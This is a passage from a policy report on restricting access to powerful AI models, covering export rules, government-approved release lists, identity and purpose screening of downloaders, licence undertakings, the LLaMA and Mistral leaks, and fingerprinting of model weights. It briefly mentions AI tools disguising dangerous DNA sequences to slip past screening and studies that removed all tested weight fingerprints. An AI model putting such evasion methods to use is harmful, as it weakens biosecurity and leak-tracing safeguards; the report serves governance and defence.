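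The law might also favour the government more in a case about downloads than in one about hosted access. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a hosted model's answer as a release of the underlying technology, because the user never receives the weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the Anthropic order partly because it believed Commerce had exceeded its powers. But according to Harvard Law Review, handing over weights probably is a release, so a developer with a gated download could not rely on the argument that users receive only answers. The developer would have to rely on the exclusion for published material, which may not cover a model behind a restrictive gate.

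A nationality test would conflict with the European Commission's condition that user verification must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Fable 5 had no open-source status, but a downloadable model offered only to US citizens and residents would probably lose that status. A rule against supplying named military organisations would be easier to defend because it would relate to the risk rather than the applicant's country of origin.

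Restrictions on one country's models can also make other countries' open models more attractive. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. They consider this a response to US policy, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Still, foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2, and no government could switch it off.

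### Customer approval for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to Mythos's.

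OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as a small group of trusted partners whose participation the company had shared with the government. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 partners or say what kinds of organisation they were.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company had sent officials a list and received feedback on it, but they could not share details of how the White House was deciding.

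This arrangement can use information that no developer has, since a government may know from its intelligence agencies that a seemingly respectable company is a front. But an organisation left off the list would have had no published criteria to meet and no obvious body to ask for a review.

Government testing continued during the preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off*, 2026). Whether the government formally approved the release is disputed. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that permission was required or granted, citing a 2 June executive order that bars mandatory licensing of AI models before release. OpenAI said that its participation was voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's position, and that such a process should not become the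 long-term default.

A similar arrangement for an open-weight model could let a few approved organisations test the weights for a short period before public release. Officials can consider 20 or even 100 organisations one at a time, but not the tens of thousands of people who download a popular model. They would also have to be more certain about each organisation, since they could not cut it off once it had the weights.

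### Privacy and the fear of being on a list

Identity checks leave a record of who requested a model. The developer of a gated model can download a file from Hugging Face with each applicant's username, profile name, email address and time of request. This list is harmless for most models, but if a model helps people engineer viruses, the list identifies people interested in doing that, and thieves or hostile governments might want it. A leak would be more serious if the records included copies of passports.

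A developer can reduce the danger by storing less personal data. Once someone has checked an applicant's passport, the developer can delete the image and needs to keep only the name, the date and the result. An outside verification service could instead hold the names and tell the developer only that an applicant had passed. Investigators with a court order could still get an applicant's name from the service.

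Carter and Butchello's interviews suggested that some scientists worry more about the government than about thieves. The usual remedy is an independent platform, but the GPT-5.6 preview suggests that this is not enough, because officials saw the customer list even though OpenAI ran the service. A scientist who fears losing a grant needs to know who can see users' names.

The law would therefore need to limit when an independent platform must give names to officials, for example by requiring a court order in a particular investigation. A few participants in Carter and Butchello's project suggested linking the monitoring of hosted tools to law enforcement when warranted. Without a clear rule for when that is warranted, such a link would confirm some researchers' fears.

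Providers can also rely on people who already know the applicant. Carter and Butchello suggest that a research funder or scientific network could run a platform for its own members, since membership would help establish that they are legitimate. One small foundation in their case studies gives access to biological datasets this way, and it has not needed formal checks because it has mostly worked with people it already knows. This approach requires fewer documents, but newcomers have nobody to vouch for them.

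### Researchers outside well-known institutions

According to Carter and Butchello, common measures of legitimacy favour users at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An independent developer has no institutional address, and a scientist at a small company may have published nothing because the work is confidential.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not just software, to evaluate each applicant's information. Another stressed that all legitimate users should have free or cheap access. To allow flexibility, the level 2 and level 3 checks accept a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the usual evidence. A dishonest applicant can also give a reasonable explanation, which makes the checks easier to evade. At level 3, the call or identity document limits this risk.

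An independent researcher who fails the download checks could start with hosted access, which has lighter NTI requirements, and apply for the weights later.

Some exclusion results from badly designed procedures. *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, by liangzi001, describes one case. An independent developer in China asked to use Meta's image model to make 3D graphics, and Meta rejected the request without giving a reason. The developer then published a project page as evidence of identity and purpose, but could not submit a corrected form because Hugging Face does not let rejected users apply again.

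hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, reports a similar rejection. This applicant wanted a model from the same family for robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology, so an institutional affiliation is no guarantee of approval. Both applicants gave Chinese affiliations or addresses, but neither knew why Meta had refused, and the posts do not prove that nationality was the reason.

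Developers also have trouble telling applicants why they were rejected. A user on Hugging Face's forum said that their Stanford laboratory, which asks applicants for its medical models to show valid ethics training, rejects some people because of errors in their forms. The laboratory could not enter a reason on the website. Developers can add one through a script, but the user found that applicants did not see it. An honest applicant could therefore lose access permanently over a mistake that nobody had pointed out.

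A regulator that requires a developer to screen people who apply to download a model could also require the developer to publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and accept corrected applications. These changes would take little work. Judging unfamiliar applicants more fairly would take more, because someone has to spend time on each one. Developers could share that work through a common platform, which could also apply the same criteria to all their models.

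### Deterrence and attribution

Verifying who downloads a model may discourage misuse, but it doesn't make misuse impossible. A scientist with a career to lose might hesitate to misuse a model, or to give it to a stranger, if investigators could find the download record. Someone with a stolen identity or the protection of a foreign state would not worry about the record. The effect is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the misuse it deters.

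A list of downloaders can also help investigators work out who was responsible for an attack (attribution), especially if the list is short. Investigators could contact all 20 or so organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview in a day, but a list of 100,000 names would be useful only alongside other evidence, such as a suspect's name or the approximate date of a download. If the model leaks, the list shows who could have leaked it but not who did, unless the developer has marked each copy differently.

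Identity is more useful to a host, which can connect a name to what the person does with the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, though it admits this policy hurts its relations with customers. Hosts can also start with a light check and, as Carter and Butchello suggest, ask for more from people who send unusually many requests.

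If a developer finds a dangerous fault after release, it can also use verified contact details to ask the people who downloaded the model to stop using it or install a corrected version. It cannot reach people who gave disposable addresses or got their copies from somebody else.

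## Requiring a legitimate purpose

After verifying an applicant's identity, the developer tries to establish what they want the model for. The reviewer has to infer the applicant's plans from evidence about their past, so the result is less certain than a passport check. Purpose screening mainly stops people who can't produce a plausible record, and is much less effective against a trained scientist who works in the field and has bad intentions.

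### What a reviewer can check

- **A stated reason** costs the applicant a few sentences, and a chatbot can write a convincing one. It is still worth recording, because a host can later compare it with what the user does.
- **A record in the field**, such as publications or conference talks, takes years to build. It shows what someone has done before, not what they plan to do next, and newcomers don't have one.
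- **A funded project** has usually persuaded a funder that the plan makes sense. Asking for proof of funding excludes unfunded work and is awkward for companies with confidential projects.
- **An institution's confirmation** puts somebody else's reputation at stake. The reviewer should find the institution's contact details independently, since an applicant could supply a friend's phone number.

Requiring proof of a grant or a colleague's confirmation suits more dangerous models, because faking either usually takes forged documents or an accomplice, whereas an applicant can invent a reason alone.

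Carter and Butchello use all four kinds of evidence at the top two risk levels of the NTI framework, where they also want stronger proof of identity. The table lists their checks for people who want the full model.

| Risk level | What the applicant needs | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3, medium | A reason to access the tool | Publications, conference attendance or an ORCID profile (a public record of a researcher's work); whether the employer has a relevant mission; a reasonable explanation if other evidence is not convincing; completion of training on misuse, if a course exists |
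| 4, high | A specific project that requires the tool | Everything at level 3, plus the project plans, using evidence such as grant documents, the institution's support or oversight, and contact with another person there who knows the plans |

The level 3 checks don't quite match the condition they are meant to enforce. They establish that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, but a virologist with a good publication record could pass without giving a reason for wanting the tool. A regulator that adopts the framework should also require a written statement of purpose at this level.

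At level 4, the project must require the tool, so the reviewer has to decide whether a less dangerous tool would do. Someone with relevant expertise has to read the plans to determine this, because a grant letter isn't enough.

Some good reasons for access also aren't tied to a project. Carter and Butchello want reviewers to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons whenever possible, but a scientist who referees a paper has no grant for that work. The scientist could provide a letter from the journal's editor instead of a grant.

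### How UK Biobank decides

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers and has let outside researchers apply for the data since 2012. It supplies data, not AI models, but its experience of judging researchers' purposes is useful here. UK Biobank's *Apply for access* describes most of the process.

1. The researcher registers, with a CV or a link to a profile page as evidence of their record (UK Biobank's *AMS User Guide* lists both options). Staff review registrations within 10 working days, according to BSMS's *UK Biobank resource pack*, a medical school's guide for applicants.
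2. Staff look for evidence that the researcher has done high-quality health research and works for a legitimate organisation with a record of it. They also check sanctions lists.
3. The researcher describes the project and the data it needs. In-house scientists judge whether it is health-related research in the public interest, and whether it could cause harm, for example by perpetuating stereotypes.
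4. If the scientists have doubts, they refer the proposal to an expert Access Committee, which can seek ethics advice.
5. After approval, the researcher pays a fee. Someone other than the lead researcher signs a standard contract on the institution's behalf.

Staff can settle straightforward cases, which leaves the committee free for difficult ones. UK Biobank also no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*, so it doesn't have to judge each of those individually.

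UK Biobank has approved more than 4,500 applications and rejected "many others". Without the number of rejections, outsiders can't work out how strict it is.

The evidence on delay is better. A successful application to UK Biobank took about 19 weeks in April 2020, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020), and UK Biobank was aiming for 12 weeks by the end of that year. The 19 weeks included the time applicants took to answer questions, pay and get the contract signed. But that is a long time to wait for an AI model. DeepMind took two or three days to approve requests for AlphaFold 3's weights, though its check was much lighter.

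Handling applications also takes staff time between decisions. UK Biobank (2026) reports that its staff typically receive 750 queries a week from researchers, 35% of which concern applications and registration. That is more than 50 such queries every working day.

A data provider can also use the stated purpose to decide how much data to share. NIHR BioResource (2026), a separate British health research scheme, reports that it gives researchers only the minimum data their work requires. Unless a developer has made a reduced version of its model, it can't do this with weights, and an applicant who needs the model for one harmless task also receives all its other capabilities.

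UK Biobank keeps checking researchers' purposes after it approves their projects. Institutions file annual reports, and staff check whether publications match the proposed projects and list the registered researchers as authors. A model developer could ask downloaders for similar reports, which might catch a scientist who had drifted from an approved project. Checking publications would not catch someone who used the model to design a weapon, because that person would not publish a paper about it.

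### When an approved project goes wrong

In April 2026, UK Biobank found three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, that offered its participants' data for sale. It traced data in the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers reported that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. They said this person was a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations. It believes nobody bought the data.

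Better screening of the projects' purposes might not have prevented this, because the people who reportedly took the data had never applied. The projects could have been genuine and the registered researchers well qualified. Vouching for one scientist's purpose does not give an institution control over everyone who shares that scientist's office.

UK Biobank's own monitoring also missed the listings, and the organization learned of the first from an anonymous tip. It banned the institutions involved and closed its research platform to everyone, though most users had no connection with the hospitals. More than 20,000 researchers lost access, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

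Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that UK Biobank will vet applicants more closely as it reopens in stages, reviewing the identity, qualifications and data management of both researchers and institutions. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing on the staged reopening for 16 December. Checking how an institution protects sensitive files makes sense for model weights too, since a careless institution can leak them even if the applicant is honest.

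### DNA orders and the Microsoft–IBBIS release

Companies that make DNA to order have an advantage over both UK Biobank and model developers, because the order shows what the customer wants. They can therefore reserve their most demanding checks, such as a biosafety officer's signed approval, for the orders that justify them. Carter and Butchello give no figures for refusals or delays.

A developer who releases weights can't sort applicants this way, because a cautious vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker request the same file. The host of a model can come closer to the DNA companies' approach because it sees what each user requests.

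Microsoft contributed to a 2025 study in *Science* that tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences so that companies' DNA screening would miss them. Some of the resulting data and tools could have helped people evade or probe the screening, so Microsoft arranged with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) to provide tiered access to them.

Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed small international organisation whose case closely matches this release. It held the code for disguising sequences, a dataset of disguised sequences with information on which were likely to work, and a record of what the screening had caught and missed. It was considering three conditions for access, with the requirements depending on which materials a person wanted:

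- proof of identity
- an affiliation with the life sciences
- a reasonable explanation for wanting the materials

Users would also sign an agreement with terms suited to those materials. These checks do not meet level 4 of the NTI framework because an applicant would not need a funded project.

Even so, the organisation said resources were a key challenge. It had already spent staff time on the plan and expected to spend more on verifying each user. It might also have to pay legal fees for the agreements and export control advice. It wanted ready-made templates and guidance on how strict to be. A university group releasing one model would need the same help.

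### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a more complete, three-tier system for biological AI tools, borrowing from the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify their clients and watch for money laundering. The paper argues that software can't reliably tell whether a new protein would be dangerous, because comparing it with known pathogens misses designs that are unlike anything in the database. It therefore recommends that hosts pay more attention to who is using a tool and why.

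- **Tier I, institutional gatekeeping:** A researcher applies through their university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The host accepts requests only from institutions it trusts, and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences.
- **Tier II, output screening:** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can freeze a suspicious result while a person checks it against the user's declared purpose.
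- **Tier III, behavioural monitoring:** The host looks for patterns over time, such as repeated suspicious results or use that doesn't fit the declared research. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the value of a declared purpose with two users who generate similar virus-like proteins. One is developing influenza vaccines, so a reviewer lets the work continue. The other, who claimed to be analysing the genomes of mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy), has no obvious need for viral proteins, so their work gets a closer review. Distinguishing the two users requires both the sequence and the stated purpose.

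The host decides how much to demand of an institution. It might look for a biosafety committee, government-funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a good record with earlier requests. It would demand less for access to a small protein model than for access to a model that can design whole genomes.

Institutions also have a reason to vouch carefully, because a host can cut off an entire institution if it repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of users and institutions that have lost access, so that offenders can't just move to another service.

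An independent researcher can ask an institution to act as sponsor. The sponsor vets the researcher and the project and takes responsibility for oversight. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. This is doubtful, because a university that sponsors an outsider takes on work and potential blame and may get nothing in return, so it has good reason to refuse even people it considers safe.

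They also expect little inconvenience for researchers, who would make one request and then mostly work without interruption. Judging by UK Biobank's 19 weeks, even one request can be a considerable inconvenience. The proposal leaves review deadlines and appeals to each host, but a regulator should decide both.

### What remains after a download

Output screening and behavioural monitoring both depend on the host seeing what the user does, so neither tier works if the user downloads the weights and runs them privately. The person who claimed to study mitochondria can then generate viral proteins without anyone noticing the mismatch.

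Institutional gatekeeping is still possible when models are downloaded, because it happens before access, but it is weaker. A host punishes careless institutions for misuse it detects, and most of the evidence would come from monitoring. After a download, the evidence would have to come from a tip-off, a publication or a criminal investigation. The penalty is also smaller, because a ban can keep an institution from getting the next model but can't take back the current one.

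Feldman and colleagues accept that open models bypass their system entirely, and conclude that the tools it covers must not be open source. They suggest that the US government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on hosted services. A regulator that wants to leave a model downloadable could use their proposal to organise vouching, but not to check whether people kept to their stated purposes.

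Monitoring would be expensive even for a host. UK Biobank estimated it would need more than 80 full-time staff to manually check the files researchers take off its platform, so it is buying an automated system.

### A hypothetical example with 20,000 applicants

Screening is difficult when very few applicants are dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 people apply for a model and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that screening stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others.

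| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 19,990 | 20,000 |
| Refused | 8 | About 400 | About 408 |
| Admitted | 2 | About 19,590 | About 19,592 |

The screening is accurate by most standards, but it turns away 50 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops, so about 98% of the people it refuses are innocent. Developers therefore should not treat a refusal as evidence against someone. If they pooled their refusals in a shared blacklist, nearly everyone on it would be harmless. The lists that Feldman and colleagues propose are safer because they cover people who lost access for misuse.

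Requiring a legitimate purpose is more effective when the developer hosts the model than when it lets users download the weights. Suppose the requirement stops eight out of ten people who would misuse the model. A host can cut off the other two once it notices the misuse, but if they can download the weights, either of them can post them for the eight who were turned away.

If ten malicious applicants each have an independent 80% chance of being refused, the chance that all are refused is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one gets the weights about 89% of the time. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten out, the developer would have to refuse each one about 99% of the time. It would probably then refuse many more legitimate applicants too.

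Screening is less effective if malicious applicants can reapply under new names. If each attempt is independent and has an 80% chance of rejection, about half of them will get in within three tries (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

The time needed for the reviews is easier to estimate. At 30 minutes per application, 20,000 applications would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one full-time reviewer. A second review of all 408 refusals would take only about 400 hours, even at an hour each. If it reversed three-quarters of the mistaken refusals, 300 more legitimate users would get the model. Some malicious applicants would appeal too, so the second reviewer should ask for new evidence rather than just reread the form.

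The result also depends heavily on how many people apply. If 1,000 people apply for a specialised tool and 10 are malicious, the same screening still stops eight of them but refuses only about 20 legitimate applicants.

### Specialised tools and general-purpose models

A specialised biological tool has a limited set of sensible uses. If someone asks for a model that designs gene-therapy viruses, a reviewer can ask which disease they are working on and who will do the laboratory work. Feldman and colleagues point out that most biological designs need laboratory testing before they have any practical effect, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. A genuine user will therefore often have colleagues and project documents that a reviewer can check.

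People download a general-purpose model to write software, translate letters, tutor children or satisfy their curiosity. Most have no project plan, and many could not list all their uses in advance. Even when applicants state their purpose truthfully, the reviewer learns very little. Someone who really is building a customer service chatbot gets a model with the same knowledge of virology as everyone else's, and can later use it for something they never mentioned.

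Feldman and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see little reason for people outside cutting-edge biology to have unsupervised access to tools that could design pandemic agents, but acknowledge that a wide range of people have legitimate uses for popular language models.

Purpose screening could still work for a general-purpose model if the developer offers everyone a reduced version and screens only the people who want the complete one. Reviewers would then have far fewer applicants and a narrower question to answer. Anthropic divided hosted access in a similar way between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the EU, however, a developer that limits a model to approved purposes risks losing the model's open-source status, as it would with a research-only licence.

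Even for specialised tools, harmful purposes can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a virus is or how readily it spreads. It could help one user develop a vaccine and another design a more harmful variant. Both users might work in virology and ask for the same predictions, and the malicious user would lie about their purpose.

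### Who should decide

The developer usually understands the model best but may be badly placed to judge its users. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) points out that many groups around the world make these tools, often in academic or start-up laboratories with little money. It estimates that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein model, would cost about $10,000 to train. Paying someone to review applications could soon cost more. A commercial developer may have the staff, but it also has an interest in refusing competitors.

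A shared hosting platform could review applicants instead, so a small laboratory could release a restricted model without reviewing them itself. Hugging Face currently leaves this review to developers.

The applicant's institution knows things that neither the developer nor the platform can easily find out, such as whether the project exists and who supervises it. But institutions want their own scientists to have the best tools, so a regulator should rely on institutions to confirm facts and leave the decision on access to someone with less to gain.

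Governments are better at setting rules than at reviewing thousands of applications. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, already divides the work this way. Federal law determines which agents to control and who may never have them, the Justice Department assesses the risk from individuals, and registered institutions manage day-to-day access. The UK takes a similar approach to genetic data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for how approved users get the data, while organisations such as UK Biobank handle the applications.

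Feldman and colleagues would have the government vet individual researchers only for the riskiest models, and they consider such vetting the hardest option to put into practice. The government could instead check names for the platform against what it knows about front organisations, without reviewing every project.

The same arrangement could work for downloadable models. The state would write the criteria and list the people to whom nobody may supply a model, institutions would confirm the facts, and an independent platform would decide on each application. Refused applicants could appeal to people who had not made the original decision.

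Writing fair criteria will be harder than dividing up the work. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning tiered access to an AI platform for responding to new diseases. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen call for clear, objective criteria that CEPI defines in advance. Experts at CEPI's meetings, including a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, stressed that judgments about who is trustworthy must also depend on context.

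These aims conflict when a good applicant doesn't fit the criteria. A public health officer in a country with few research grants may urgently need a vaccine design tool but have no funded project to cite. The platform could publish a list of acceptable evidence for each condition, such as a health ministry's letter in place of a grant, and let reviewers accept other evidence if they record why. It would also need a faster route during outbreaks, when a vaccine team can't wait 19 weeks.

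## Requiring downloaders not to pass the model on

Identity checks and purpose screening apply only to people who ask the developer for a model, not to those who get a copy from an approved user. A redistribution undertaking, in which each recipient promises to limit sharing, is meant to close this gap. In the EU, such a promise will probably make the model lose its open-source status, so a regulator should be confident that the promise has some effect.

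### What the recipient promises

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* set the terms for the company's first LLaMA models in 2023. Recipients:

- could copy, modify and distribute the model only for non-commercial research
- could not transfer the licence or grant it to anyone else
- had to include the licence with any copy they distributed
- could not use the model for military purposes or surveillance, or remove its protections
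- lost their rights automatically if they broke any of the terms

This licence controls sharing less firmly than a regulator would want. It allows distribution for research and does not explicitly limit it to people Meta has approved. A scientist who sent the weights to a colleague at another university could argue that this was distribution for research. The licence also does not require recipients to store the weights securely, report a leak or delete their copies when it ends. Meta later added a deletion requirement, which appears in the Llama 3.1 terms that the security company CrowdStrike reprints in its product documentation.

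A stronger undertaking would list the people who may use the copy and where they will keep it. It would also cover fine-tuned versions, since these keep most of what the original model learned, and let the regulator enforce it. The LLaMA licence gave outsiders no rights, so a regulator that discovered a breach would have had to persuade Meta to act.

Users accept a click-through licence by ticking a box or pressing a button. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that most US courts treat online terms as a binding contract if users had reasonable notice of them. A signature therefore adds little to the contract's validity, but it is better evidence of who agreed. If a university's legal office signs, the developer also knows that the university is bound. The LLaMA licence let users accept for their employer by declaring that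 they had the authority to do so, but a click does not prove that they had it.

Signed agreements take more time and money. One small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies put considerable time and legal fees into terms for sharing its datasets, because no single agreement suited everyone who had contributed data. Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for standard templates.

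### Sharing terms in the NTI framework

| Risk level | Who may receive a copy from a recipient | Suggested agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | An open-source licence, such as the MIT licence, which requires only that the copyright notice and licence text stay with the software |
| 2, low | Other identifiable, legitimate users | A licence that limits sharing to those users |
| 3, medium, and 4, high | Nobody | A licence that forbids sharing, possibly with a signature instead of a click |

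Under Level 2, any recipient who wants to share the model would have to check the next person's email address and affiliation, and the developer might never learn that person's name. It would be simpler for a biologist, for example, to send colleagues to the developer, who already has a process for checking them.

At levels 3 and 4, the agreement has to define what counts as sharing. If a laboratory keeps the weights on a server that 10 people can use, the developer needs to decide whether one signature covers all of them. The safest option is for the agreement to name all 10 people and require the laboratory to ask before adding another.

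Carter and Butchello also suggest terms that oblige recipients to keep any built-in safeguards.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced four language models of 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. Meta said it chose a non-commercial research licence to prevent misuse.

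About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The models then spread over BitTorrent. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that one person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Meta acknowledged only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Nellis reports in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that the company planned to continue giving its models to approved researchers.

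On 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about a repository called llama-dl. Meta (2023) claimed copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA and alleged that the repository and all or most of its copies infringed those rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also complained to Hugging Face about an application on its platform. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a member of Hugging Face's staff, asked Meta and the application's owner to discuss the complaint in public.

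Both requests relied on Meta's claimed rights in the model. Meta had little choice, because it could not enforce a researcher's promise against people who had never accepted the licence. The requests did not affect the torrents, which had no host to receive a notice.

In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the leak as regrettable but predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but thought Meta had not assessed the risks enough before releasing LLaMA. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent public release. They also asked whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers.

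Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023. Its licence, reproduced in Oracle's *Licensing Information User Manual MySQL HeatWave 9.4.0 Commercial*, allowed recipients to pass the model on as long as they included the agreement.

### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Other users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one test.

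VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed to run on cheaper hardware and carried a watermark.

Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down. A comment from his account on the Hugging Face page suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution", and the model was still there when VentureBeat published its article. Mistral had little to lose from an old model staying online, since it was already working on better ones. If the model had been dangerous, the public would have had more to lose than Mistral did, which is a good reason for a regulator to have its own power to enforce an undertaking.

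Mistral had given the model to only a few selected customers, but it still leaked. The customer's employee who leaked it may never have seen their employer's agreement with Mistral. An undertaking should make an organisation responsible for its staff and require it to tell them about the restriction.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each recipient has a probability p of leaking the model. The probability that one recipient keeps the promise is 1 − p. If n recipients act independently, the probability that all of them keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is:

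1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an invented value for p of 0.1%, or one recipient in a thousand.

| Recipients | Probability of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% |

To keep the risk of a leak at 10% with 1,000 recipients, the developer would need recipients so reliable that only about one in 9,500 would leak the model. Adding recipients therefore quickly cancels out the benefit of careful vetting.

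Nobody knows the value of p. The LLaMA leak does not provide an estimate, because the number of researchers who had the model by then is not public. The value surely also depends on the model, since many people wanted LLaMA but few would bother to pass on a tool that predicts the stability of one family of enzymes.

The independence assumption is doubtful too. Recipients at the same university may keep their copies on one server, so a single break-in would expose all of them. For a given p, this clustering makes a first leak less likely than the formula implies. If 1,000 recipients shared 50 servers, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking, the overall risk would be about 5% instead of 63%.

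Other simplifications make the formula underestimate the risk. It counts a company as one recipient even if 50 of its employees can copy the file. It also leaves out time, although people keep their copies for years. If the risk is 0.1% per recipient per year, 200 recipients over five years create the same 63% risk as 1,000 recipients over one year.

Given these figures, a promise not to pass the model on is better suited to specialised models with perhaps a few dozen users, such as the riskiest biological tools. For a popular general-purpose model, a regulator should assume that at least one downloader will break the promise.

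### Noticing a leak and finding its source

Developers learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks easily because the people responsible advertised them. Developers can also search hosting platforms and file-sharing sites for copies, or test whether a suspicious online service responds like the restricted model. These methods won't detect a copy passed between people on a hard drive. A criminal group has no reason to announce that it has a stolen model, so the most dangerous leaks may also be the hardest to notice.

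Once a copy turns up, the developer can trace it to a recipient if every copy carries a different mark.

1. Before each download, the developer adds a hidden mark to the weights and records which recipient will get it. The mark may be a pattern in the numbers themselves. It may also be a secret prompt to which only that copy gives a particular answer, often called a fingerprint.
2. When a leaked copy appears, the developer looks for the pattern or tries the secret prompts. Prompts have the advantage that they also work on a model running behind somebody else's online service, where the developer cannot see the weights.
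3. The developer compares the result with its records and identifies the recipient whose copy matches.

Ten marks, each either present or absent, would be enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart if all of them survived, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The developer needs many more in practice, because fine-tuning or other ordinary changes to the model may remove some.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama 3.1 8B without making it less useful, and the fingerprints persisted after standard fine-tuning (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025).

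Marks are much less reliable against someone trying to defeat them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested 10 recent fingerprinting methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and completely evaded detection for all 10 while keeping the models useful. In 2026, Carter and Butchello likewise listed watermarks among the safeguards that people can remove once they have the full model. Marking is therefore more likely to identify a careless employee than a foreign intelligence service.

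A regulator also has to consider false matches. Suppose a test matches an innocent recipient once in 10,000 comparisons. If the developer compares a leaked copy with the records of 5,000 recipients, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%. Even a correct match only identifies which copy leaked. It doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it, because someone may have stolen the file from the recipient's computer. The developer should look for other evidence, such as access logs, before accusing anyone.

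VentureBeat's account does not say whether Mistral identified the employee through the watermark. The company had only a few customers, so it may not have needed the watermark.

Marking each copy also complicates delivery. Hugging Face's gate sends everyone the same files, so the developer would have to prepare and send a separate copy for each recipient. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model is 130 gigabytes. Storing marked copies for 1,000 recipients would take 130 terabytes, unless the developer created each copy on request and kept only a record of its mark.

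### Who the developer can sue

A developer that has identified the leaker can sue for breach of contract. To act against everyone else who has a copy, it needs a right that binds people who never agreed to the contract. Copyright is such a right, but Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley's main reason is that US copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's billions of individual numbers. The Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley consider training a model similar.

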